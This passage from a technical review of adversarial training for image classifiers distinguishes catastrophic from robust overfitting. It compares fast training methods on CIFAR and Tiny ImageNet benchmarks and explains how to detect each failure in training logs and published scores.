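N-FGSM draws the random starting perturbation from a range wider than the allowed radius and does not clip the result. With noise of up to 16/255 and a step of 8/255, a pixel value could change by as much as 24/255 during training. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli similarly found that random-start FGSM tolerates larger radii without clipping. N-FGSM still needs only two gradient computations per update.

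GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient-alignment penalty, keeps the loss close to linear around each image. It takes a lot of compute because the penalty contains a gradient, which training has to differentiate again to update the weights.

Pan and Yao compared these methods under equal conditions. They reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods in a single codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with three seeds and no extra data, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR and a PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack for a selection:

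| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 s |
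| PGD training | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 s |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information from the training perturbations. N-FGSM and GradAlign reached almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, but GradAlign took 2.9 times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign was less accurate than N-FGSM and took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training (28,575 seconds).

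Pan and Yao compare single-step methods with multi-step PGD training. They state that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without averaging. The single-step methods probably used averaging, so PGD training with averaging is the fairer reference. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM was 2.7 points behind PGD training with averaging and 3.4 points ahead of PGD training without it. The best single-step methods came close to PGD training with averaging in less than half the time.

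The benchmark scores each method at the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, so it can't show whether any of them loses accuracy later in training through robust overfitting. GradAlign collapsed in the 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run of Li, Wu and colleagues, showing that a method that is stable in a short run may still fail in a long one. The benchmark gives no comparable figures for N-FGSM.

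### Short bursts of PGD

Li, Jana and colleagues propose using PGD only when needed. They first found that some apparently successful FGSM runs also collapse briefly. They measured accuracy every ten batches in the last five epochs of two 30-epoch runs and saw robust accuracy drop suddenly in both. One network recovered within a few batches, while the other never did. They conclude that a random start helps mainly by letting the network recover.

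Their remedy works as follows:

1. Train with random-start FGSM.
2. Every 20 batches, measure PGD accuracy on a random batch of validation images.
3. If accuracy has fallen by more than 10 points since the last check, train with PGD-10 for the next 20 batches.

In a test without random starts, the network lost its robustness several times but regained it after each burst. Such losses were much rarer with random starts. A burst of 20 batches needs 220 gradient computations instead of 40, so it adds about a quarter of an FGSM epoch's computation.

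Some of the bursts may be false alarms. If each check uses 128 images and accuracy is near 50%, the difference between two checks has a standard deviation of about 6 points from sampling alone. A drop of more than 10 points would then occur by chance in about one check in twenty, or roughly once per epoch. The PGD batches that these false alarms regularly add could help prevent a collapse, so the remedy may not depend entirely on detecting one.

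Li, Jana and colleagues report that using this method as a warm-up for PGD training gives better robustness in less time than PGD training alone. Their comparison used early stopping, so it does not show whether robust overfitting remains.

### Penalties on the change in output

A collapsed network often gives very different class scores to an image and its FGSM version, even though its loss on the FGSM version is low. Ordinary FGSM training does nothing about this difference, whereas a penalty on it does. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, derive a loss that contains such a penalty. If $f(x)$ is the vector of class scores and $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ is its change under attack, then

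$$L(f(x+\delta)) \;\le\; L(f(x)) + \Delta^{\top}\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

The bound holds because the cross-entropy loss is convex in the class scores and its second derivative is at most 1/2 in every direction. Training on the right-hand side of the bound lowers the loss on the clean image and limits how much the attack can change the scores. You and Lee report that this makes existing single-step methods more robust without much extra training time. But the bound applies only to the perturbation used in training, so it does not guarantee a low loss under PGD if the one-step attack has become ineffective.

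Results with such penalties vary greatly between datasets. NuAT was among the best single-step methods on CIFAR-10 but scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 3.29 points. Pan added a second penalty, on the squared change in each image's scores, to NuAT's. With the penalty strengths used for CIFAR-10, this method reached only 11.20% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. Reducing NuAT's penalty by about two thirds and raising the other increased this to 27.15%.

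### Weight decay, cutout and mixup

Rice and colleagues tested whether standard remedies for ordinary overfitting also prevent robust overfitting. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 and tuned the strength of each remedy. The remedies included weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, and an $\ell_1$ penalty on their absolute size. They also included cutout, which hides a randomly placed square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

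Accuracies in the table are on test images, with PGD-10 as the attack. The untreated network comes from the replication by Bennouna and colleagues:

| Remedy | Robust, best | Robust, final | Decline | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 46.1% | 7.1 | |
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.2 | 81.8% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 4.4 | 84.1% |
| Weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 8.8 or 5.0 | 84.3% |
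| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 | 83.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 | 76.7% |
| Unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 6.9 | 77.0% |

The paper's figures for weight decay are inconsistent, so its final robust error is uncertain. The main table gives 55.2 as both the final error and its difference from the best error of 46.4, but the difference is a misprint. A more detailed appendix table gives the difference as 8.8, which fits a final error of 55.2, but gives the final error as 51.4, which would make the difference 5.0. The text repeats 55.2 but also describes weight decay as the better of the two penalties, which is true only if the final error was 51.4. By either figure, weight decay was much less effective than early stopping.

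Stronger penalties removed the decline, but only by preventing the network from fitting its training data well. Accuracy was then equally low on attacked training and test images.

Cutout worked best when it hid squares 14 pixels wide, about a fifth of the image. Larger squares reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. With mixup, robust test accuracy fluctuated but generally kept improving, so the 2.8-point difference may mostly reflect an unusually good epoch rather than a steady decline. Mixup also had the lowest clean accuracy at the end of training.

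None of these remedies produced a better final network than early stopping, and adding early stopping to them gave little improvement. Rice and colleagues tested them only in PGD training, so the results do not show whether they prevent a collapse. In related tests with FGSM training, neither an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights nor RandAugment on every image prevented a collapse.

### Extra data

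If robust overfitting comes from having too few training images, adding more should reduce it. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, using labels predicted by an ordinarily trained classifier. Half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images, which doubled the computation per epoch.

The slow decline largely disappeared, but robust test accuracy varied by almost 10 points between epochs, even after training had converged. Final accuracy averaged 52.9%, about the same as with early stopping alone. The best checkpoint reached 59.8%, which Rice and colleagues call the only significant improvement over early stopping that they found.

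Some of that improvement may be luck. They chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images. That accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs, so the highest of many values would be well above the average even if the network had stopped improving. Choosing the checkpoint with separate validation images would show how much of the gain remains. Carmon and colleagues, whose recipe they followed, reached 61.5% with a larger Wide ResNet.

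According to Pan and Yao, leading entries on RobustBench rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Their own benchmark excludes such data because it makes training methods hard to compare, and because synthetic images that closely resemble the test images may inflate measured robustness. A high score with synthetic data therefore does not necessarily mean that the data removed robust overfitting.

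### Weight perturbation and averaging

Wu, Xia and Wang improved robustness on test images by training a network to withstand small changes to its weights. Lin and colleagues (2024) developed a version for single-step training that, according to You and Lee, adjusts the size of the weight perturbation for each layer.

Weight averaging takes less compute, because it only requires updating a running average of the weights after every batch and testing the averaged model. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet. Training took 1% longer on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%.

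A flatter loss surface would explain the improvement, since averaged weights tend to lie in flatter regions. Averaging may also reduce robust overfitting, but both scores come from the best validation checkpoint, so they show a higher peak and not necessarily a smaller decline afterward. It is also unclear from the benchmark's description whether the two versions differed only in averaging.

In single-step training, weight averaging does not stop the current weights from collapsing, but it often delays the collapse of the averaged network, which is the one tested. Pan examined the published curves of the benchmark's collapsed runs. On CIFAR-10, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights in 4 of 11 such runs and stayed robust to the end of training in the other 7. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs whose curves show it, 1 to 29 epochs after the current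 weights.

The delay is limited because the robust weights gradually count for less in the average. With a decay rate of 0.9995 per batch, ten epochs after the collapse only about 15% of the average comes from weights from before it.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan uses this delay to repair the network during training. The method with the two output penalties already measures validation accuracy under PGD-10 after every epoch, and Pan adds a rule:

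1. Record the highest validation accuracy so far.
2. If the current accuracy is more than 8 points below it, replace the current weights with their average.
3. Leave at least three epochs between resets and allow no more than five in total.

The threshold is based on observed runs. Over 600 epochs of stable training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its earlier peak, but in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse it was at least 9.6 points below. Setting the threshold too low does less harm than setting it too high. A threshold of 3 points caused unnecessary resets but barely affected the result, while a threshold of 10 missed the first abnormal epoch of one run, which then ended with 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack.

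With the reset rule, four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. PGD training with weight averaging reached almost the same accuracy but took about twice as long. Without the rule, two of the four runs collapsed, and Pan concludes that the reset removes the risk of collapse.

The seed-by-seed results support only the weaker claim that the rule may have prevented one of the two collapses. Without the rule, the runs with seeds 1 and 2 collapsed. With it, only the seed 2 run triggered any resets (three according to the text, four according to a table). The seed 1 run finished at 50.40% without a reset, so the rule can't have prevented a collapse there. Its different outcome may come from the added measurements, which can change which seeds collapse.

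The rule would also have missed the original collapse with seed 1, because validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% even though test accuracy under AutoAttack was only 7.57%. The four-run average therefore includes only one rescued run. Further tests confirm that the reset itself helped that run. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, without detection, gave 49.99%, while changing the loss instead gave 7.05%.

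The reset barely helped plain FGSM training, which reached 38.34%, about one point more than in the benchmark. Without the limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to drift in the average, so that each reset returns the network to a point that is already losing robustness. The method therefore depends on the output penalties to keep the average robust.

None of the four reported runs on CIFAR-100 or the three on Tiny ImageNet triggered a reset, so their AutoAttack accuracies of 27.15% and 20.47% are due to the penalties, not the rule. The rule is also unlikely to help against robust overfitting. A slow decline of 7 points would stay below the threshold, and by the time it reached 8 points, the average would consist mostly of weights from the decline.

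## Telling the two apart in training logs and in papers

Both failures lower a network's accuracy on attacked test images, so a drop in that accuracy does not show which one has occurred. Rice and colleagues write that catastrophic overfitting "can be detected by a stronger adversary on the training set", because the network has overfitted to the weak attack it trained on. They describe robust overfitting as a loss of robustness on test images under the training attack itself, which "cannot be detected on the training set".

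Each half of the criterion changes either the attack or the images, but not both. A typical log of single-step training contains FGSM accuracy on training images and PGD accuracy on test images, so both the attack and the images change. The difference between these two accuracies combines the attack gap with the robust generalization gap.

### Four accuracies per epoch

Keeping the gaps apart takes four accuracies, from two attacks on two sets of images. This is how each one behaves when FGSM training collapses and when robust overfitting sets in:

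| Images | Under the training attack | Under a stronger attack with the same radius |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Rises in both failures | Falls to near zero in a collapse, rises in robust overfitting |
| Validation images | Rises in a collapse, falls in robust overfitting | Falls in both failures |

A typical log contains only the top left and bottom right figures, and each moves in the same direction in both failures. The other two figures distinguish the failures.

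A workable procedure is:

1. Before training, set aside 1,000 validation images and choose 1,000 training images to use for every measurement.
2. After each epoch, hold the weights fixed and attack both sets, once with the training attack and once with a stronger attack. Use the same random starting points every time.
3. Record the four accuracies and the clean accuracy on both sets, and compute the two gaps.
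4. Save the weights, and at the end run AutoAttack on the best and final checkpoints.

The accuracy that training code prints can't replace the measurement on training images, because it is an average over an epoch in which the weights keep changing. The stronger attack must also differ from the training attack. PGD-10 is reasonable for a network trained with FGSM, but a network trained with PGD-10 needs PGD-50 or AutoAttack, because using PGD-10 for both would make the attack gap zero by construction.

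Running PGD-10 on all 2,000 images adds about 20% to the gradient computations of an FGSM training epoch on CIFAR-10 and about 4% to those of a PGD-10 training epoch. PGD-50 would double the computation of the FGSM epoch, so running it about every tenth epoch is better.

Detecting catastrophic overfitting takes far fewer images than detecting robust overfitting. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.4 points for a batch of 128 images, 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Catastrophic overfitting usually lowers robust accuracy by about 40 points, so a single training batch is enough to detect it, and Wong and colleagues used one. In the published log of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points per epoch during robust overfitting, so detecting it takes many images and a comparison over tens of epochs.

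Measuring robustness once per epoch is enough to identify a lasting collapse, but only after it has happened, because the steep part of the fall can take less than a quarter of an epoch. It will miss a collapse that reverses within a few batches.

If training averages the weights, the log should include results for both the current and the averaged weights, since the averaged weights can stay robust long after the current ones have lost their robustness. Averaged weights also need fresh batch-normalisation statistics. Pan found that averaged weights tested with their stored statistics did no better than guessing.

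### Three worked cases

The figures in this table are invented. They describe three FGSM runs on CIFAR-10, with PGD-50 as the stronger attack. Accuracies are percentages and gaps are in percentage points.

| Run and epoch | Training, FGSM | Training, PGD-50 | Validation, FGSM | Validation, PGD-50 | Attack gap | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, epoch 20 | 50 | 46 | 49 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
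| Collapse, epoch 21 | 88 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Decline, epoch 105 | 58 | 54 | 51 | 46 | 4 | 8 |
| Decline, epoch 200 | 75 | 70 | 46 | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Both, epoch 105 | 58 | 54 | 51 | 46 | 4 | 8 |
| Both, epoch 150 | 70 | 65 | 48 | 42 | 5 | 23 |
| Both, epoch 151 | 91 | 2 | 84 | 1 | 89 | 1 |

In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD-50 falls to near zero on both training and validation images, while accuracy under FGSM jumps on both. In robust overfitting, the gap between FGSM and PGD-50 accuracy barely changes, and accuracy under both attacks rises on training images and falls on validation images.

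The run with both failures slowly loses 4 points of validation accuracy under PGD-50 between epochs 105 and 150, then loses 41 more in the next epoch. Someone with only the best and final checkpoints would see a single 45-point loss and might attribute all of it to the collapse. A stronger training attack could prevent the 41-point loss, but the slow loss would remain and probably grow over the rest of the run.

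The robust generalization gap in that run shrinks from 23 points to 1 at the moment of collapse because the network loses its robustness on both the training and test images. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the two robust accuracies.

If all four accuracies fall together, the network has become less robust even to the training attack on the training images. Neither catastrophic overfitting nor robust overfitting does this, so unstable training or too high a learning rate is a more likely cause.

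### Why speed and size do not decide

Wei and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting, in which robust test accuracy drops suddenly to near 0%, from robust overfitting, in which it decreases gradually. This description fits most runs on CIFAR-10, but there are exceptions in both directions.

The size of the drop in accuracy does not distinguish the two on ImageNet. The network that Rice and colleagues trained there with an $\ell_2$ limit lost 31.8 points of accuracy under its training attack and ended at 5.2%. This was not the catastrophic overfitting seen with FGSM, because accuracy under the training attack stays high when that attack stops working.

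How fast robust accuracy changes doesn't reliably distinguish the two either. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one-step DeepFool, the collapse took almost 30 epochs. Rice and colleagues trained a network with extra unlabelled images, and its robust accuracy moved by almost 10 points between epochs without collapsing.

Smoothing a curve can also make a sudden fall in robust accuracy look gradual. Rice and colleagues averaged their ImageNet curves over windows of ten epochs because the raw values were noisy. The same averaging would turn a 40-point fall within one epoch into a decline of 4 points per epoch over ten epochs.

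### A numerical rule for a collapse

Pan defines a collapse by numbers that anyone can check in a log. A run has collapsed if three conditions hold for accuracy on validation images:

- accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch;
- it then stays below 10% for the next three epochs;
- accuracy under FGSM remains above 30% throughout.

The second condition excludes brief dips. The third excludes a network that has stopped working, since it would also do badly under FGSM. The rule uses no training images, but like the criterion of Rice and colleagues, it relies on a strong attack succeeding where the training attack fails. Robust overfitting lowers accuracy under both attacks, and on CIFAR-10 the drop is much too slow to meet the first condition.

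The thresholds suit CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 but work poorly in other settings. On CIFAR-100, plain FGSM training reached only 21.42% accuracy under PGD-10 in the benchmark by Pan and Yao, so it could not lose 30 points. The best method reached 32.64%. Pan still counts nine collapsed runs on CIFAR-100 and must have used a looser threshold there. A relative threshold, such as a loss of two thirds of the accuracy under PGD, would avoid this problem.

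The rule would also miss the slow DeepFool collapse and the collapsed network of Zhao and colleagues at 16/255, which kept 11.40% accuracy under PGD-10 but had 0.08% under AutoAttack. The rule is better used to confirm clear cases than to rule out a collapse.

A growing gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not a reliable advance warning of catastrophic overfitting, because Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs. An alarm should therefore trigger when the gap jumps, not when it passes some small fixed value. Pan also tried two statistics used to study systems near a tipping point, the variance of a curve and the correlation between its successive values. Computed from one reading per epoch, they gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs.

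Batch-level measurements were more promising. Pan tracked the cosine between the training-attack direction and the PGD direction. Over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, or about eight epochs, its variance rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and the correlation between successive values rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Pan saw this in both of the runs measured in this detail, but two runs are too few to base an alarm on.

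### Measurements that mislead

The obvious mistake is to test with too weak an attack. Pan's collapsed network, for example, still had 86% accuracy under PGD-3. Three steps of 2/255 move a pixel value by at most 6/255, so PGD-3 cannot reach the edge of the allowed range from its centre. Pan warns that comparing models using attacks of different strengths can rank them wrongly if some have collapsed.

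Accuracy under PGD-10 can also mislead. In one of Pan's control experiments, the procedure for choosing a checkpoint picked a collapsed one because its validation accuracy under PGD-10 was 43.2%, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.5%. The collapse was visible in its 74.0% accuracy under FGSM and in the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which was 0.055, compared with about 0.8 in a healthy network. Pan suggests multiplying the validation accuracy by this cosine when choosing a checkpoint. The collapsed checkpoint would then score about 0.02, while a healthy network with the same accuracy would score about 0.35.

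That correction does not help with another of Pan's runs. The network had a validation accuracy of 59.2% under PGD-10 and a cosine of 0.854, which both look healthy, but on the test set it scored 25.62% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution and that no measurement on validation images could have revealed the failure.

The evidence does not support that conclusion very well, because the comparison changes both the attack and the images. Pan reports accuracy under PGD-10 for the validation images, but under PGD-50 and AutoAttack for the test images. Separating the two effects would require test accuracy under PGD-10 or validation accuracy under PGD-50. Sampling error is about 1.6 points for 1,000 images, which is too small to explain the difference. Gradient masking can explain it, and the 18-point gap between PGD-50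 and AutoAttack on the same test images is direct evidence of masking. It is also unclear how the network could have memorised the 1,000 validation images, since they were not in the training data.

Clean accuracy would probably have looked suspicious too. This network had 92.58% on clean test images, compared with 79% to 81% for the healthy networks. Its clean validation accuracy was probably about as high, since validation and test images come from the same source. Clean accuracy does not rise in every collapse, but a jump of 12 points is a good reason to run AutoAttack on a few hundred validation images.

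Pan also ranked 500 validation images by how hard they were for each network under AutoAttack. The rankings were similar across healthy networks, even those trained with different methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. A collapsed network's ranking had an average correlation of 0.386 with the others. Much of the similarity reflects how hard the images are without any attack, since a ranking by clean difficulty reached 0.79. The comparison could help confirm a suspected collapse, but it requires running AutoAttack anyway.

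### What a published score can hide

Plain FGSM training collapses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, yet Pan and Yao report that it averages 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points. Those numbers look like the results of a stable but weak method.

The explanation is that the benchmark's result for plain FGSM comes from the averaged weights at the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under PGD-10. In Pan's runs with the same recipe, the current weights had collapsed by epoch 21 of 100. A collapsed checkpoint has almost no accuracy under PGD-10, so the selected one comes from before the average lost its robustness. Pan therefore calls that result "EMA-rescued".

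The clean accuracy of 69.17% fits this account. It is the lowest of the 21 methods in the table and close to the 71.14% that Wong and colleagues measured when they stopped plain FGSM training at its collapse. The 37.28% is therefore a result for plain FGSM with a form of early stopping, and most of the 100 epochs probably did not improve it.

The small standard deviation is misleading for a similar reason. Pan and Yao measure training stability by the spread between runs. That spread is large when a method collapses in only some runs, but it can be very small when the method collapses in every run at about the same epoch. By this measure, plain FGSM looks more stable on CIFAR-10 than N-FGSM (0.41 points) or GradAlign (0.62).

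The same table shows how checkpoint selection can miss a collapse. ELLE's scores are consistent with two similar runs and one collapsed run. The collapsed run would then have had about 47% accuracy under PGD-10, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack. Its PGD-10 accuracy would have been only 6 points below that of the other two, so choosing a checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy could not reliably exclude it.

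Readers can look for such cases by computing the attack gap, which is PGD-50 accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, the gap is between 2.0 and 6.3 points for 19 of the 21 methods, but 14.7 for ELLE and 13.1 for SSAT, the method in which Kim and colleagues shorten each image's perturbation. The SSAT runs had not collapsed, since they agreed closely and kept 38.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, but PGD clearly overstates their robustness.

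A paper's choice of checkpoints limits what a reader can conclude about either failure:

| Accuracy reported under a strong attack | Collapse | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint, test images | Hidden | Hidden |
| Final checkpoint, test images | Visible as accuracy near zero | Hidden, since there is nothing to compare it with |
| Best and final checkpoints, test images | Visible as a loss | Visible as a loss, but not always distinguishable from a collapse |
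| Best and final checkpoints, training and test images | Identifiable | Identifiable |

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli test the final network to find out whether training collapsed, and the best checkpoint to find out how robust a method can be.

A small difference between the best and final checkpoints may be noise. The best checkpoint is the highest of many noisy readings, and the highest of 50 independent readings lies on average 2.2 standard deviations above their mean. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.41 points over the last five epochs, so noise could account for about 0.9 of the 8.2 points lost. In their run with unlabelled images, the standard deviation was ten times larger, so noise alone could produce the whole 6.9-point difference.

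### Confusions of name and citation

The standard references are easy to confuse because the same three people wrote both in 2020. Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting, and Rice, Wong and Kolter named robust overfitting. Each paper recommends a form of early stopping, but the first uses a batch of training images to decide when to stop, while the second uses a validation set. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli mistakenly write that Wong and colleagues use a small validation set to stop before the collapse.

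Their definition of the collapse is otherwise among the clearest, because it names both attacks and both sets of images. They also correctly credit Rice and colleagues with finding that the best network is not the final one. Wei and colleagues cite the right papers for each failure too, but they describe catastrophic overfitting only in terms of test accuracy, omitting the measurement that distinguishes it from robust overfitting.

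Surveys sometimes define terms too broadly. In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey of distribution shift, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use "adversarial overfitting" for both the large generalization gap that Schmidt and colleagues measured and the decline that Rice and colleagues found. They also define robustness as consistency between training and test errors, and accept that a model that does very badly on both would count as robust. By that definition, a network that has collapsed to 0% accuracy under PGD on both training and test images is robust, but one with robust overfitting is not.

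A related mistake is to call a gap between training and test robust accuracy a decline in test robust accuracy. A reader who took Prach and Lampert's "robust overfitting" to mean a decline might recommend early stopping, but this would not have helped in their experiments because longer training did no harm.

Bai and colleagues use the word "overfitting" in another sense. They write that training only on PGD images leads to overfitting of adversarial examples, and they credit methods that gradually strengthen the attack during training with relieving it. Their source for the problem dates from 2018, two years before either failure had its name. They describe the benefit as better accuracy on clean images with robustness preserved, which does not show whether these methods prevent a collapse or a decline in robust test accuracy. Any claim that a method reduces "overfitting" needs to be checked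 for evidence of either effect.

Their summary table shows the danger of comparing accuracies under different attacks. It lists accuracy under PGD for most methods but gives 50.50% under FGSM for the method of Kim and colleagues. That figure is plausible for a healthy network, but the collapsed network that Kim and colleagues measured reached 95.1% under FGSM, which would have been the highest accuracy in the table.

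The word "catastrophic" also has an unrelated meaning in learning theory. Theorists who study models that fit noisy training data perfectly call the overfitting benign if the error on new data approaches the best possible value as the number of training examples grows. They call it tempered if the error levels off above that value, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, ends up no better than guessing. These terms describe ordinary test error, with no attack involved, whereas a network's robust accuracy can collapse during FGSM training while its error on clean images remains low.
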